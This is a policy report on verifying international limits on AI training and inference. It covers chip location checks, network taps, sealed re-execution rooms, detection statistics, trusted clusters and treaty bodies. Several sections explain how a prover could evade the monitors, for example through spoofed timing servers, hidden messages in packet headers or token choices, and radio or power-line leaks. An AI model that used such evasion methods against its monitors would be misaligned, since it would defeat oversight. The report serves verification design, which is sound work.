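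The US government, the chip maker, a cloud company or a neighbouring state could own the servers. Nvidia has already built location software that times replies to its own servers. In December 2025 it presented the software as optional for customers. If Nvidia owned the servers, it would make the chips, hold the list of public keys and time the replies, while having a commercial interest in good relations with the customer. Government ownership would remove that interest but would look more like espionage to the buyer.

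An attacker who took control of the server in Singapore could make it record 4 milliseconds for a chip in Guangzhou, whose real reply would take at least 26. He could also copy the server's software and credentials to a machine in Guangzhou, which would take genuine measurements under a false Singapore location. Either way, any smuggled chip he chose would pass. If he switched the server off, the supplier could not verify the location of any chip in the region and would face thousands of failed checks at once. Anyone who read the server's records would also learn how many chips had answered and from which internet addresses.

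A second server with a different owner would make the location check harder to defeat. A chip within 400 kilometres of Singapore is at most about 700 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, and should normally answer a server there in well under 10 milliseconds. A reply from Guangzhou would take at least 25 milliseconds. If the supplier accepts only chips that answer both servers quickly, an attacker has to compromise both.

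That protection fails if both servers rely on the same list of keys. An attacker who could add false keys to Nvidia's list could make a nonexistent chip appear to be in Johor, and both servers would confirm its position even if they were working correctly. The supplier would need independent copies of the list, and someone would have to compare them with the serial numbers of installed chips. That would again require inspectors on site, though they might need to visit only a sample of sites.

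### The Gulf data centres

The Persian Gulf agreements tie chip deliveries to American control more closely than sales to Southeast Asia have. Exports of advanced AI chips to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia have needed American licences since 2023, so the American government could bargain over who would run the data centres. The three arrangements in the table differ in how much of the work an American company does. The entries are based on company and government announcements from 2024 and 2025.

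| | Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | Microsoft's cloud in the Emirates | Humain, Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the buildings | G42, an Emirati company, builds the site | Microsoft or local partners such as Khazna, a G42 company | Humain, a Saudi state-backed company |
| Who operates the chips | OpenAI and Oracle | Microsoft | Humain, or American partners such as xAI |
| Who checks customers | The American operators, under terms that the two governments agreed | Microsoft, with an assurance agreement that both governments helped to develop | Humain for its own customers, under the terms of its US licence |
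| What the host can veto | Land, power, building permits and visas for inspectors | The same | The same, and which customers Humain accepts |

In the first two cases, the United States has leverage over the operator as well as the chips. It could order Microsoft or Oracle, both headquartered in America, to cut off a customer in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates could object and create difficulties for the operator, but the United States would not need a G42 employee to carry out the order.

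The United States has less control when a Gulf company runs the chips itself. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. If Humain stopped reporting, the department could refuse the next shipment, but it could not log in and stop a computing job.

The November 2026 rule may have strengthened the American position in the Emirates. Holland & Knight write that shipments there need a licence unless only pre-approved entities take part, although the Emirates are not among the five countries named in the bureau's summary of the rule.

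Having American companies operate the data centers is a good way to address the fear that a Gulf company will pass computing power to China, but it does much less to enforce a limit on training runs. If OpenAI trained a forbidden model in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI and its partner Oracle would be the ones running the site, so the problem of collusion that Heim and colleagues describe for American cloud companies would arise there too.

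### Objections from hosts

Singapore and Malaysia decline to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though they expect companies on their territory to take them into account. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong told reporters that Singapore was working on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. This would let the United States carry out checks without requiring Singapore's police to apply American law. Wong also complained that the United States had not provided all the information Singapore asked for.

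Supporters can reply that these are conditions of a sale, and a country that dislikes them need not buy. This is partly fair, but the November rule is harsher than an ordinary contract because it applies to chips that buyers have already paid for and installed, and because the bureau threatens import restrictions against governments as well as companies. The hosts also bear heavy costs. YTL Power, whose data centre business has exposure to Megaspeed, lost an eighth of its market value in a few days in November.

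Pressure can still improve domestic monitoring. Malaysia introduced its export permit in July 2025, after smuggling allegations earlier that year, and its new disclosure duty after the Megaspeed affair. Such rules give the host country's regulator records it lacked before, and they remain in force even if the United States turns its attention elsewhere.

### The H20 dispute

China objects to the monitoring feature itself. The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. On 31 July 2025, shortly after Washington agreed to let sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, hidden ways for an outsider to get into or control the chip. The regulator's notice mentioned calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, but gave no technical evidence. Nvidia denied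 that its chips contained backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and argued that building them in would be dangerous for everyone. In the following weeks the Chinese authorities still discouraged companies from buying the H20.

A location check is much narrower than a backdoor. The chip only has to sign a random number, and it doesn't need to be able to send out a customer's data or shut itself down. A manufacturer could publish the code for outsiders to examine. That might satisfy a Malaysian operator, but it probably wouldn't satisfy the Chinese government, which would still have to trust an American company that the chip runs the published code.

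China had other reasons to turn down the H20, including a wish to support its own chip makers, so the dispute is weak evidence of how much the fear of backdoors mattered. But the proposed Chip Security Act gave the regulator an argument against buying American chips, even though it was only a bill and the H20 had no mandatory location check.

### When buyers have another supplier

Every new condition makes a rival's chips more attractive, and the supplier loses its leverage over any buyer that switches. China is furthest along in switching, since it already makes some of its own AI chips. If Huawei or another Chinese company could export good chips in large numbers, a data centre in Malaysia could serve Chinese customers without any American paperwork.

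Huawei's chips are not yet a comfortable choice for buyers outside China. In May 2025, just after the United States warned that using Huawei's advanced AI chips could breach American export rules, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project on Huawei chips. Her office soon withdrew the remarks. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, so most buyers outside China still have no other source for a large order.

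The supplier has real leverage, but it may not last, and how long it lasts depends partly on how the supplier uses it. Requiring an occasional signed reply gives buyers little reason to pay more for worse chips from elsewhere, while cutting off half of Malaysia's data centre business would give them a much stronger reason to do so.

### Who monitors the supplier

The supplier may also fail to act on what it finds. The Commerce Department opened its Megaspeed investigation in 2024 and visited the company in June 2025, but did not move to put it on the Entity List until November 2026. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the department of delaying restrictions despite repeated security warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also thought Commerce had acted late. President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary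 Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid damaging relations with China, The Korea Times reports. The Commerce and Justice departments defend their record and point to charges against seventeen defendants in other smuggling cases.

A supplier that profits from a sale and also judges the buyer's honesty has a conflict of interest, much as a cloud provider does with its largest customer. Nvidia limits the Chinese business of its cloud partners to 49 per cent and asks them for some customer information, but it makes its money by selling chips. The US government has a financial interest in sales too, since Trump announced in December 2025 that it would take 25 per cent of the proceeds from certain chips sold to China.

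The larger gap is in the United States itself. Most AI compute is there, and export controls do not apply to a chip that an American company buys and uses at home. Even in the five countries with new licensing, American-owned data centres are exempt if they report to the American government. China would not learn from any of this whether an American laboratory was keeping to an agreed limit.

Defenders of monitoring by the supplier country can answer that export controls exist to watch foreign buyers, and that a treaty could cover the supplier separately. A location check would work as well on a chip in Indiana as on one in Johor. Taiwan manufactures most of the chips and the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, so either could in theory attach conditions to how American data centres use the chips. Neither has tried, and Taiwan relies on American military support.

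## The case for the verifier's own equipment inside the other side's data centres

Export controls give China no way to check an American training run, and the United States would hardly trust China's own logs. If the two governments agreed to limit training runs, each could ask to put its own measuring equipment in the other's data centres. An American device would then monitor the cables of a Chinese data centre, and a Chinese device would monitor those of the American data centre at New Carlisle.

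The main weakness of self-monitoring is that the operator writes the log. If the verifier's own device hashes the data directly from the cable, the operator has no chance to edit the record first.

The host has good reason to refuse, though, because a device on an AI data centre's cable can give the other side access to customers' questions and possibly the model itself. Proposals for monitoring between rivals therefore let the host check everything the foreign device sends out.

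### Cameras and gates

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the full report behind the MIRI summary, describes the simplest version, which requires no access to the data. Each country declares where its AI data centres are and how many chips each one holds. Inspectors then visit and use the chips' unique identifiers to look for a random sample of them.

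Between visits, cameras have to show that nobody removes, adds or alters a chip. Data centres already have cameras, and the operator could share the footage, but Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would more likely install their own. An operator could feed old footage into a system it controls, but to fool an inspector's camera it would have to tamper with the device or cover the lens, which the inspector might notice.

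The host and the foreign inspectors would also jointly monitor a few gates through which everything, especially chips, would enter or leave. This idea comes from the START nuclear treaty. Existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough if the monitoring were joint. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip counts could be ready in under a year and jointly monitored gates in under two. They would also like countries to move their chips into fewer buildings, whoever owns them, so that there are fewer gates to monitor.

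Cameras can help to prevent a forbidden training run, even though they can't distinguish one from a busy chatbot. The two sides could wire the chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast cables inside each pod and only a low-bandwidth connection out of it, because training needs heavy traffic between chips while answering text questions needs very little traffic in or out of the pod. Inspectors would check the wiring, and cameras would show whether anyone added a cable, so nobody would need to see the operator's code.

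Experiments in MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* support the idea that limiting interconnect bandwidth can prevent training while allowing inference. The engineering firm Amodo Design has built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of single server trays. But a connection slow enough to prevent training might also be too slow for images and video, and new training methods that need less communication could get around the limit. A bandwidth limit would also not be enough for a treaty that allowed some training runs, or allowed inference only with approved models. Such a treaty would need equipment that records what the chips did.

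### Following one request through the system

Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper, describes equipment that the verifier owns inside the data centres of the other side, the prover. The paper assumes the worst case, in which the prover is a government colluding with all its companies to break the rules unnoticed, the verifier is a government that would like to steal the prover's models, and both have the best hackers in the world.

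Cankaya thinks a verifier would need to know more than total FLOP or the split between training and inference. Governments might agree, for instance, to run only approved models or to ban certain uses of them. He therefore wants a record detailed enough to identify every computation, though only the prover would hold it in readable form.

Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot in a monitored data centre.

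1. The question enters a group of servers over a cable with a network tap on it, and the answer leaves over the same cable. The tap sees only a stream of bytes and cannot tell where the question begins or ends.
2. The tap turns each batch of data into a hash, which does not reveal the data.
3. The hashes leave the tap over an optical fibre. A splitter divides the light, so that prover and verifier receive and store the same hashes. Each side notes the time of arrival itself, because a dishonest tap could hide information in the last digits of a timestamp.
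4. The prover calculates the hashes again from its own copy of the traffic. If they match, the tap's message contained nothing else.
5. The prover keeps the readable data (the plaintext), or keeps what it needs to reproduce them exactly. It also writes a manifest, which lists the question, answer or file that each group of hashes belongs to.
6. Later, the verifier picks some of the stored hashes at random and sends them over a one-way link into a sealed room at the prover's data centre.
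7. The prover enters the matching plaintext, the relevant part of the manifest and the technical settings of the original computation.
8. Each party has its own computer in the room. The computers check that the plaintext gives the challenged hashes, and then re-execute the computation to see whether the declared model really produces that answer.
9. They check whether the treaty allowed that model and that use.
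10. They compare their verdicts. Only a verdict on which they all agree leaves the room, again over a split fibre. If nothing is wrong, the message may consist of the challenged hashes and nothing more.

The prover fails at once if it cannot supply the data or if the data do not match the hash. If re-execution gives a different answer, someone has to investigate, since the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. If the computers get different results from each other, no verdict leaves the room, and someone has to investigate that too.

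Because the prover keeps the plaintext, the verifier can re-examine old records with better software. A cheating prover would have to anticipate detection methods that nobody has invented yet. Cankaya expects some of this software to be AI, since a keyword search would struggle to recognise a banned use.

### Running the same computation twice

Re-execution is harder than it sounds because an AI model can give slightly different results on two runs of the same question. Chips round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the result, and a tiny difference can change a word in the answer.

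The prover therefore has to record what determines the order: the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how the chips divided the work, and how many requests they processed together. Only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment during inference. Cankaya argues that a computer with this information can reproduce the original arithmetic exactly, even on a different kind of chip. He has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small language model, using a proof-of-concept program that he did not try to make fast.

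Speed is another problem, because a computer simple enough for a government to trust is probably too slow to run a large model, while a fast AI chip is too complicated to vet. Cankaya would use both. The trusted computer sends the question to the fast machine but withholds the answer that the prover claims to have produced, so the fast machine has to work it out itself. If a compromised machine knew the claimed answer, it could easily return a match without doing the computation.

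### Who supplies, guards and inspects each part

The table divides the equipment according to Cankaya's design.

| Component | Who supplies it | Who or what guards it | Who may inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers | Prover | Joint monitoring of everyone who enters and of the devices they touch | Inspectors from both sides may check the wiring and any seals |
| Network taps | Verifier, ideally as several simple devices from different suppliers | Constant monitoring of the taps' cabling | Both sides may check seals and who made the device; the prover also checks every hash |
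| Fibre splitters and one-way links | Not settled | The same monitoring as the taps | Both sides, if necessary by taking a part to a laboratory |
| Relay that cleans outgoing signals | Prover | The same monitoring as the taps | The verifier compares the signal before and after |
| Plaintext and manifest | Prover | Prover | Only the computers in the sealed room, for challenged records |
| Trusted computers in the sealed room | One each from the prover, the verifier and a third party | An air gap and the strictest physical monitoring on the site | Both sides may check seals and who made them; the computers check each other's results |
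| Fast machines for re-execution | Any manufacturer | The same room | Nobody has to certify the chips, because the trusted computers check the results |
| Radio and sound sensors | Verifier | Constant monitoring of their cabling | Both sides |

The sensors in the last row look for signals that bypass the taps. They send the verifier nothing except an alarm.

Cameras, sensors or "vetted guards of diverse backgrounds" could protect the equipment, but the draft leaves open which government would employ the guards. It suggests that the prover could insist on mixed teams of inspectors who watch each other, in case the verifier has recruited one of them. The verifier owns the taps and one of the computers, but the building remains on the prover's soil, so the verifier depends on the prover for access to them.

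### Why only the optical parts need mutual trust

Neither side can be sure that the other's chips do only what they are supposed to. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the distribution of certain impurities in the silicon. This adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, so it would be very hard to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms controllers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and Cankaya thinks they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

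He therefore wants the field to largely give up on chips that both sides can trust. Each party would trust only its own computer, and security would come from comparing the results. The prover's computer would not confirm a false violation reported by the verifier's, and the verifier's computer would contradict the prover's if that one cleared a forbidden workload. Either side can block a verdict, but neither can produce a false one alone. A third party's computer would make a disagreement easier to interpret, although the results from all three have to match before one leaves the room.

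This works only if all the computers receive the same data and both governments receive the same result, which the splitters are meant to ensure. In the simplest kind, the glass cores of two fibres are fused together, so light entering one fibre leaves through both. The part has no software or electronics that someone could subvert. An inspector can examine it under a microscope or, if that isn't enough, swap it for a spare and take the original away for destructive tests.

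One-way links are also simple. The sending end has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end has a light sensor but no laser. The prover can put a splitter on the link to make sure that nothing comes back.

A splitter shows the prover which hashes the verifier's tap sent, but the tap could still hide a message in the signal, for example in slight variations in timing or wavelength. The prover's relay prevents this by converting the light to an electrical signal and back, and sending the hashes on at its own pace. But the relay might alter the hashes, so a second splitter, placed after the relay, returns a copy to the tap, which compares it with the hashes it sent.

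The prover can never eliminate leakage. A dishonest computer in the sealed room could fail on purpose, and the verifier would learn one bit of information (a yes or a no) from each failure, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter, because the verifier's computer handles the prover's models and customer data. The room could be as small as three racks, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data centre. Shared rooms away from the prover's site would mean fewer places to guard, but the prover would have to send its data there.

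Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the room. These cryptographic proofs show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the verifier's computers would never handle the plaintext. The draft cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 5,000 proofs a day would occupy about 46 chips, which a large operator could easily afford. Larger models would take more computation, and making the proofs reproduce the chips' exact rounding remains an unsolved problem. Cankaya treats this approach as a fallback.

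### How many records the verifier has to check

The verifier needs to check only a tiny fraction of the records. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of the recorded workloads break the rules, and that checking one of these always exposes the violation. Each random check then has a 99.9 per cent chance of picking a record of a permitted workload. The chance that 5,000 independent checks all do so is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7 per cent, so the verifier has about a 99.3 per cent chance of finding at least one violation.

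If a share p of the records breaks the rules and the verifier makes n checks, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Random checks | Chance of detection if 0.1% of records break the rules | Chance of detection if 0.01% do | Share of violations that a clean result rules out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 3% | Above 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | Above 0.3% |
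| 3,000 | 95% | 26% | Above 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 39% | Above 0.06% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 63% | Above 0.03% |

The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so a large data centre needs no more checks than a small one. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips handles about 17 billion requests a day, so 5,000 checks would cover one request in 3.4 million.

In the same example, a violation rate of 0.1 per cent means 17 million forbidden requests a day. If the prover broke the rules only 170 times a day, 5,000 checks would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of noticing on any given day. Sampling is therefore good for finding large-scale violations, such as running an unapproved model for many users, but poor for finding a few dangerous questions, such as how to make a weapon, put to an approved model. Yet Cankaya names the banned use of approved models as the most challenging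 violation to defend against.

The checks will probably also miss some violations. If the software recognised only half of the violations it saw, the chance of detection in the first example would fall from 99.3 to about 92 per cent. More checks could make up for that, but they would produce more false alarms. If one honest record in 10,000 failed for technical reasons, 5,000 checks a day would cause a false alarm every two days on average. Treating each one as cheating would soon wreck the treaty, but routinely ignoring them would let the prover pass off real violations as errors. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for typical errors beforehand and agree on a procedure for investigating mismatches.

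He does not require perfect detection, because he assumes that a cheating government wants to remain in the treaty and keep its cheating secret. Such a government should be deterred if the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. If that loss would be twice the gain, a detection probability above 50 per cent is enough. Sampling does not deter a government that no longer cares about getting caught.

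### The taps have to see all the traffic

The calculation applies only to recorded workloads. Nobody can sample a workload that was never recorded, so the system depends above all on the assumption that all data entering or leaving the monitored servers passes a tap.

The traffic that does pass can still contain hidden messages. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author at the Oxford Hardware AI Governance Lab, describes a gateway that removes most of them. Data packets have labels, called headers, with fields that a sender can fill more or less freely. A prover could smuggle out information in those fields, so the gateway overwrites them with random numbers.

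Neither side may choose the random numbers alone, because it could hide a message in them. Each side's generator therefore commits to a number before either number is revealed, and the gateway combines the two. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes messages hidden in the timing. Both sides can check the result through splitters.

Hidden messages are harder to remove from the answers themselves. A language model often has several plausible next words to choose from, and a prover could use those choices to send a message to an accomplice posing as a customer. Re-execution catches most of this, but if it has to tolerate small rounding differences, a little hidden information can still get through. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this at about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word).

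At that rate, 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a stolen or forbidden one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is running inference and that the prover controls all the answers. Exact re-execution would prevent most of this leakage, which is why recording chip types and software versions matters so much. Faked hardware failures could leak only about 1,000 bits a day.

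The related paper *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring this leftover room. The verifier's device commits to the encrypted traffic, and the prover must later show that a permitted computation predicts randomly chosen outputs well. The better the prediction, the less information about other work the outputs can contain.

Data could also bypass the cable by radio, by sound or through the power lines. Cankaya recommends filters on the power lines and jammers that drown out radio signals. He considers it much more realistic to keep such leaks below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a ten-page document would take only about four minutes. A covert workload could therefore still be worthwhile if its useful result is short, such as the design of a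 weapon.

The gateway makes it difficult to get the results of forbidden work out, but it doesn't stop the work. A training run that stays inside the monitored area might send so little traffic across the boundary that the sampled records would barely show it. The verifier can look for undeclared work by comparing what the chips could have computed with the work that the prover has declared and the samples have confirmed. It could also tap the cables between the chips, but those carry far more data, so the taps would probably have to record random samples of the light.

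A monitored area for inference can be as small as a few hundred chips. For training, it might have to cover the whole cluster, unless the internal cables were tapped. The design is therefore more developed for inference than for the large training runs that most treaty proposals would limit.

The system does not cover undeclared data centres. A reader raised this objection in an online discussion of the draft, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, and argued that the two sides would at least need a mutually trusted way of tracking chips. The author agreed that the problem was very important but considered it out of scope and more political than technical.

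### What the draft leaves open

Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and published it partly so that experts would point out its flaws. He admits that the section on threats is underdeveloped.

The cost figures are targets. He expects governments and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For a data centre with $10 billion worth of hardware, those limits would be $1 billion and $100 million. His cost estimate for taps on the outside connections assumes that total traffic there is no more than about a hundred times the expected customer traffic, but he lists the actual make-up of that traffic as an open question.

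The equipment would also need guards. Seals and cameras help, but Cankaya does not expect any device to resist tampering by a major power without physical guarding in the foreseeable future. Guards would have to protect every monitored site for as long as the treaty lasted, and be present while technicians installed the taps. It is also an open question how to do the installation securely, and how to power the taps and the sealed room, given that a power line can carry hidden signals.

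The draft also leaves open where the verifier's end of the link should be. Someone has to store the hashes out of the prover's reach, and the link has to be safe from tampering. Cankaya suggests that the verifier keep a small outpost in or near the data centre. But the prover would have much the same control over an outpost in its own country as it has over the taps, and a longer link out of the country would be harder to guard. The taps could also sign running summaries of all earlier hashes, so that the verifier would notice if the prover dropped some of them.

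### Tests so far

Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their gateway in software but have not built it. The simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion, roughly 2,500 times as much. They think hardware could keep up, partly because other researchers have already built devices that clean packet headers at that speed, though for a single owner whom everyone trusts. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, and they call for specialists to try to break the design.

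A prover could store a forbidden model or its results inside the monitored area to use later. To rule this out, the verifier can have every memory filled with random data and then ask for random pieces of it. If the machine returns them quickly enough, there is no room left for anything else. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports measurements of this method on Nvidia H200 chips.

Amodo Design found that wiping a newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours, mainly because disks are slow to write. It estimates that wiping one tray of chips without the disks would take about 43 minutes. A full wipe every month would take up about 3 per cent of the operator's computing time, which is hard to reconcile with a total overhead of 1 per cent. Keeping the disks outside the monitored area might help, but data would then have to pass a tap each time the servers loaded a model.

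More complete tests are under way. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps and re-execution on a rack of H200s. A startup, Lucid Computing, is running a similar testbed with H100 servers. A government-funded team is trying to defeat the equipment there and has the right to publish both its failures and its successes. The post gives no results from either project. It also reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development.

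Progress on the components is uneven. According to *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for a hashing tap, Amodo Design assessed the 17 engineering tasks that taps and re-execution require and rated only four as active.

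## The case for joint sites, neutral ground and third-party monitors

In Cankaya's design the verifier owns the taps and the prover's country contains the building, but a third party already supplies one of the three computers in the sealed room. Other proposals give outsiders more to do, or move the analysis to a place that neither rival controls. "International" monitoring can mean any of three arrangements, which governments could adopt separately or together:

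- Joint ownership. Two governments buy the equipment together, and either may open it.
- Neutral ground. The analysis takes place in a third country, whoever owns the computers.
- Third-party operation. An outside body installs, maintains and reads the devices, wherever they are.

If the United States and China agreed to monitor the data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, they could jointly own the power meters, hire technicians from an agency in Vienna to maintain them, and send the readings to a computer in Switzerland. But the meters would still be on American soil, the technicians would need American visas, and the computer in Switzerland might belong entirely to China.

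### The trusted cluster

Somebody has to compare the readings from power meters and network taps with the prover's secrets. Baker and colleagues propose doing this on a trusted cluster. The verifier supplies and runs the computers because it is mainly afraid of a false result. The prover is mainly afraid of theft, so it controls the room around the computers and everything that leaves it.

The cluster has two jobs when it works with sensor readings. It checks that the declared work is real, and that all the declared work adds up to what the sensors suggest the chips did. Take a data centre with 100,000 chips whose operator says that it spent a month training one permitted model. A check might go like this:

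1. During the month, the operator regularly saves a copy of the partly trained model (a checkpoint) and gives the verifier a hash of each copy.
2. The verifier picks one minute of training at random, with a checkpoint at either end.
3. The prover brings the first checkpoint, the code and the training data for that minute into the room.
4. The cluster compares the checkpoint with its hash, repeats the minute of training, and looks at whether it arrives at the second checkpoint.
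5. It adds up the computation in all the declared work and compares the sum with the total inferred from the power meters.
6. The verdict leaves the room by a channel that the prover controls.

If the declared work makes up only 80 per cent of the total, the operator has to explain the rest, which equals the output of 20,000 chips.

The cluster can be small if the samples are short. A hundred chips of the same type would need about 17 hours to repeat one minute of work done by 100,000 chips, so they could check about 43 separate minutes a month. Repeating a full hour would take them six weeks.

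Both checks have weak points, which Baker and colleagues list among the open research problems. A prover could design code and data that pass a partial re-run while hiding something else. The comparison of totals also depends on knowing how efficiently the chips should have worked. If the prover claims that its training run reached 30 per cent of full speed when it reached 40, a quarter of the useful computation goes unreported, which in this data centre is the output of 25,000 chips. When the paper came out in July 2025, no one had built a cluster of this kind that two rival states could both secure.

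The idea goes back at least to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on detecting forbidden training runs. Shavit proposed that each chip's low-level software occasionally save a snapshot of the model in the chip's memory. Inspectors would retrieve the snapshots, and the developer would have to use its records of the training run to show how they were produced. Because those records contain many trade secrets, the checking had to be done on computers that both sides trusted. Shavit's version depends on the chip saving genuine snapshots, while the external taps and sensors in the later paper could work with chips that nobody trusts, including many already installed.

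Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a similar design in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report also published in July 2025. They want simple, single-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centres, plus one "mutually verified data center" for computations that have to stay private. They think states could have this within a few years with serious effort.

### Where to put the cluster

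A trusted cluster puts one side's AI models and the other side's checking machines in the same place, so at least one of the two has to be outside its owner's home territory.

| Location of the cluster | Which secrets travel | Who could seize them |
|---|---|---|
| The prover's own site | The verifier's computers and checking software | The prover could take the verifier's machines |
| The verifier's soil | The prover's models, code and data | The verifier could copy or keep the models |
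| A third country | Both | The host country, or a rival that puts pressure on it |

If the equipment is on the prover's site, the models hardly have to move. The risk for the verifier is that the prover could open the computers, learn how the tests work and design its next violation to pass them. Publishing the software would leave less to steal, but it would also let cheats study it. Harack and colleagues list as good practice an infrastructure that everyone can inspect, with only the content of the tests kept secret. They also advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would make it easier for a government to let foreigners in.

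If the cluster were in the verifier's country, the prover would have to send its most valuable models to a rival country. Encryption protects a model on the way there, but the cluster has to decrypt it before running it. A thief could then copy a one-terabyte model in 80 seconds over an ordinary data-centre link of 100 billion bits a second. China and the United States seem unlikely to accept this risk for a frontier model. The objection is much weaker if the United States is verifying OpenAI's models in Abu Dhabi, since those models are American.

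A third country would keep the models out of the rival's hands, but it would have both parties' property on its soil. A small host may be less interested in stealing a frontier model than a rival, and it would lose its reputation as a safe place if it stole one. But it may also be less able to resist a demand from Washington or Beijing.

Estonia has tried out the legal side of keeping equipment in another country. Under an agreement signed in 2017, it stores copies of important government databases on its own servers in Luxembourg, in a "data embassy" that Luxembourg's authorities may not enter without permission. The agreement makes a seizure clearly illegal but does not physically prevent one. Estonia and Luxembourg are also allies in the EU and NATO, so their arrangement is only modest evidence of what rivals would accept.

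Governments could also divide the work by keeping the cluster on the prover's site and storing only the hashes abroad. A typical hash is 32 bytes, so one hash an hour for a year comes to about 280 kilobytes, less than a single phone photo. The hashes from network taps would take up far more room. Several neutral countries could each hold a copy, so a prover who wanted to rewrite its history would have to alter every copy.

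In principle, rivals could also host part of each other's AI compute. If some of America's chips were in China and some of China's were in America, each government could seize the other's chips in a dispute, which might make both behave better. But this leverage would fade quickly as newer chips outclassed the ones held abroad. The United States would also be sending China chips that it is now trying to keep out of the country.

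### A treaty led by two powers

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a complete treaty organisation in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to stop the development of AI far more intelligent than humans until someone knows how to make it safe, which they think could take decades.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the monitoring. Other states with significant power or special leverage over AI could join the council later, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. They hope nearly every country will join the agreement itself, because a halt by the two leading countries alone would last only until the next country caught up, probably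 within a couple of years.

Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. These limits are low enough that the 10,000 H100 chips in the earlier example, at 40 per cent of full speed, would cross the upper limit in less than three days. Even a hundred H100s would reach the lower limit in about three days, so the treaty would affect universities and small companies as well as large ones. Scher and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that already exceeds the upper limit, having been trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

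Intelligence and police agencies would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, informants and short-notice inspections. The owners would then have to move the chips into declared facilities, where monitors would first determine whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. New chips would come under monitoring as factories made them. Concentrating the chips in fewer places would make the choice of country more important, because whoever controls the territory would control more chips.

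The proposed treaty body is less neutral than the term suggests. The proposal explicitly supports separate American and Chinese efforts to check compliance, and the two governments would sit on the council while their own data centres were under inspection. This is realistic, because neither government would stake its security on an agency's findings if it could not check them. But if they disagreed about a suspicious data centre, a two-member council would have no majority to settle the matter. Scher and colleagues admit other drawbacks, such as leaks of sensitive information and the loss of America's technological lead, and say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

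### What a shared institution can verify

Harack and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms will quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do, and that armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty may have to cover. Under these assumptions, they ask which agreements states could verify now and which would take five years of serious effort to make verifiable.

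| Type of agreement | Now | After five years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling AI resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing chips, or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Pooling works well because the members run the institution together and can see how it uses their contributions. The report's precedent is the European Coal and Steel Community, which put two industries essential for war under a common authority in the 1950s. A shared AI laboratory could work the same way, with staff from every member country at the machines. But members would learn nothing from it about the chips each kept at home unless they also agreed to monitor those chips or give them up.

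The fourth row of the table is the relevant one for a limit on training runs. The "yes" after five years depends on somebody paying for the hardware, installing it and building the shared data centre. Specialists made this assessment, and no test on this scale supports it yet.

### Three institutions that already do this kind of work

Nuclear monitoring offers working examples of several ways to divide ownership, operation and data.

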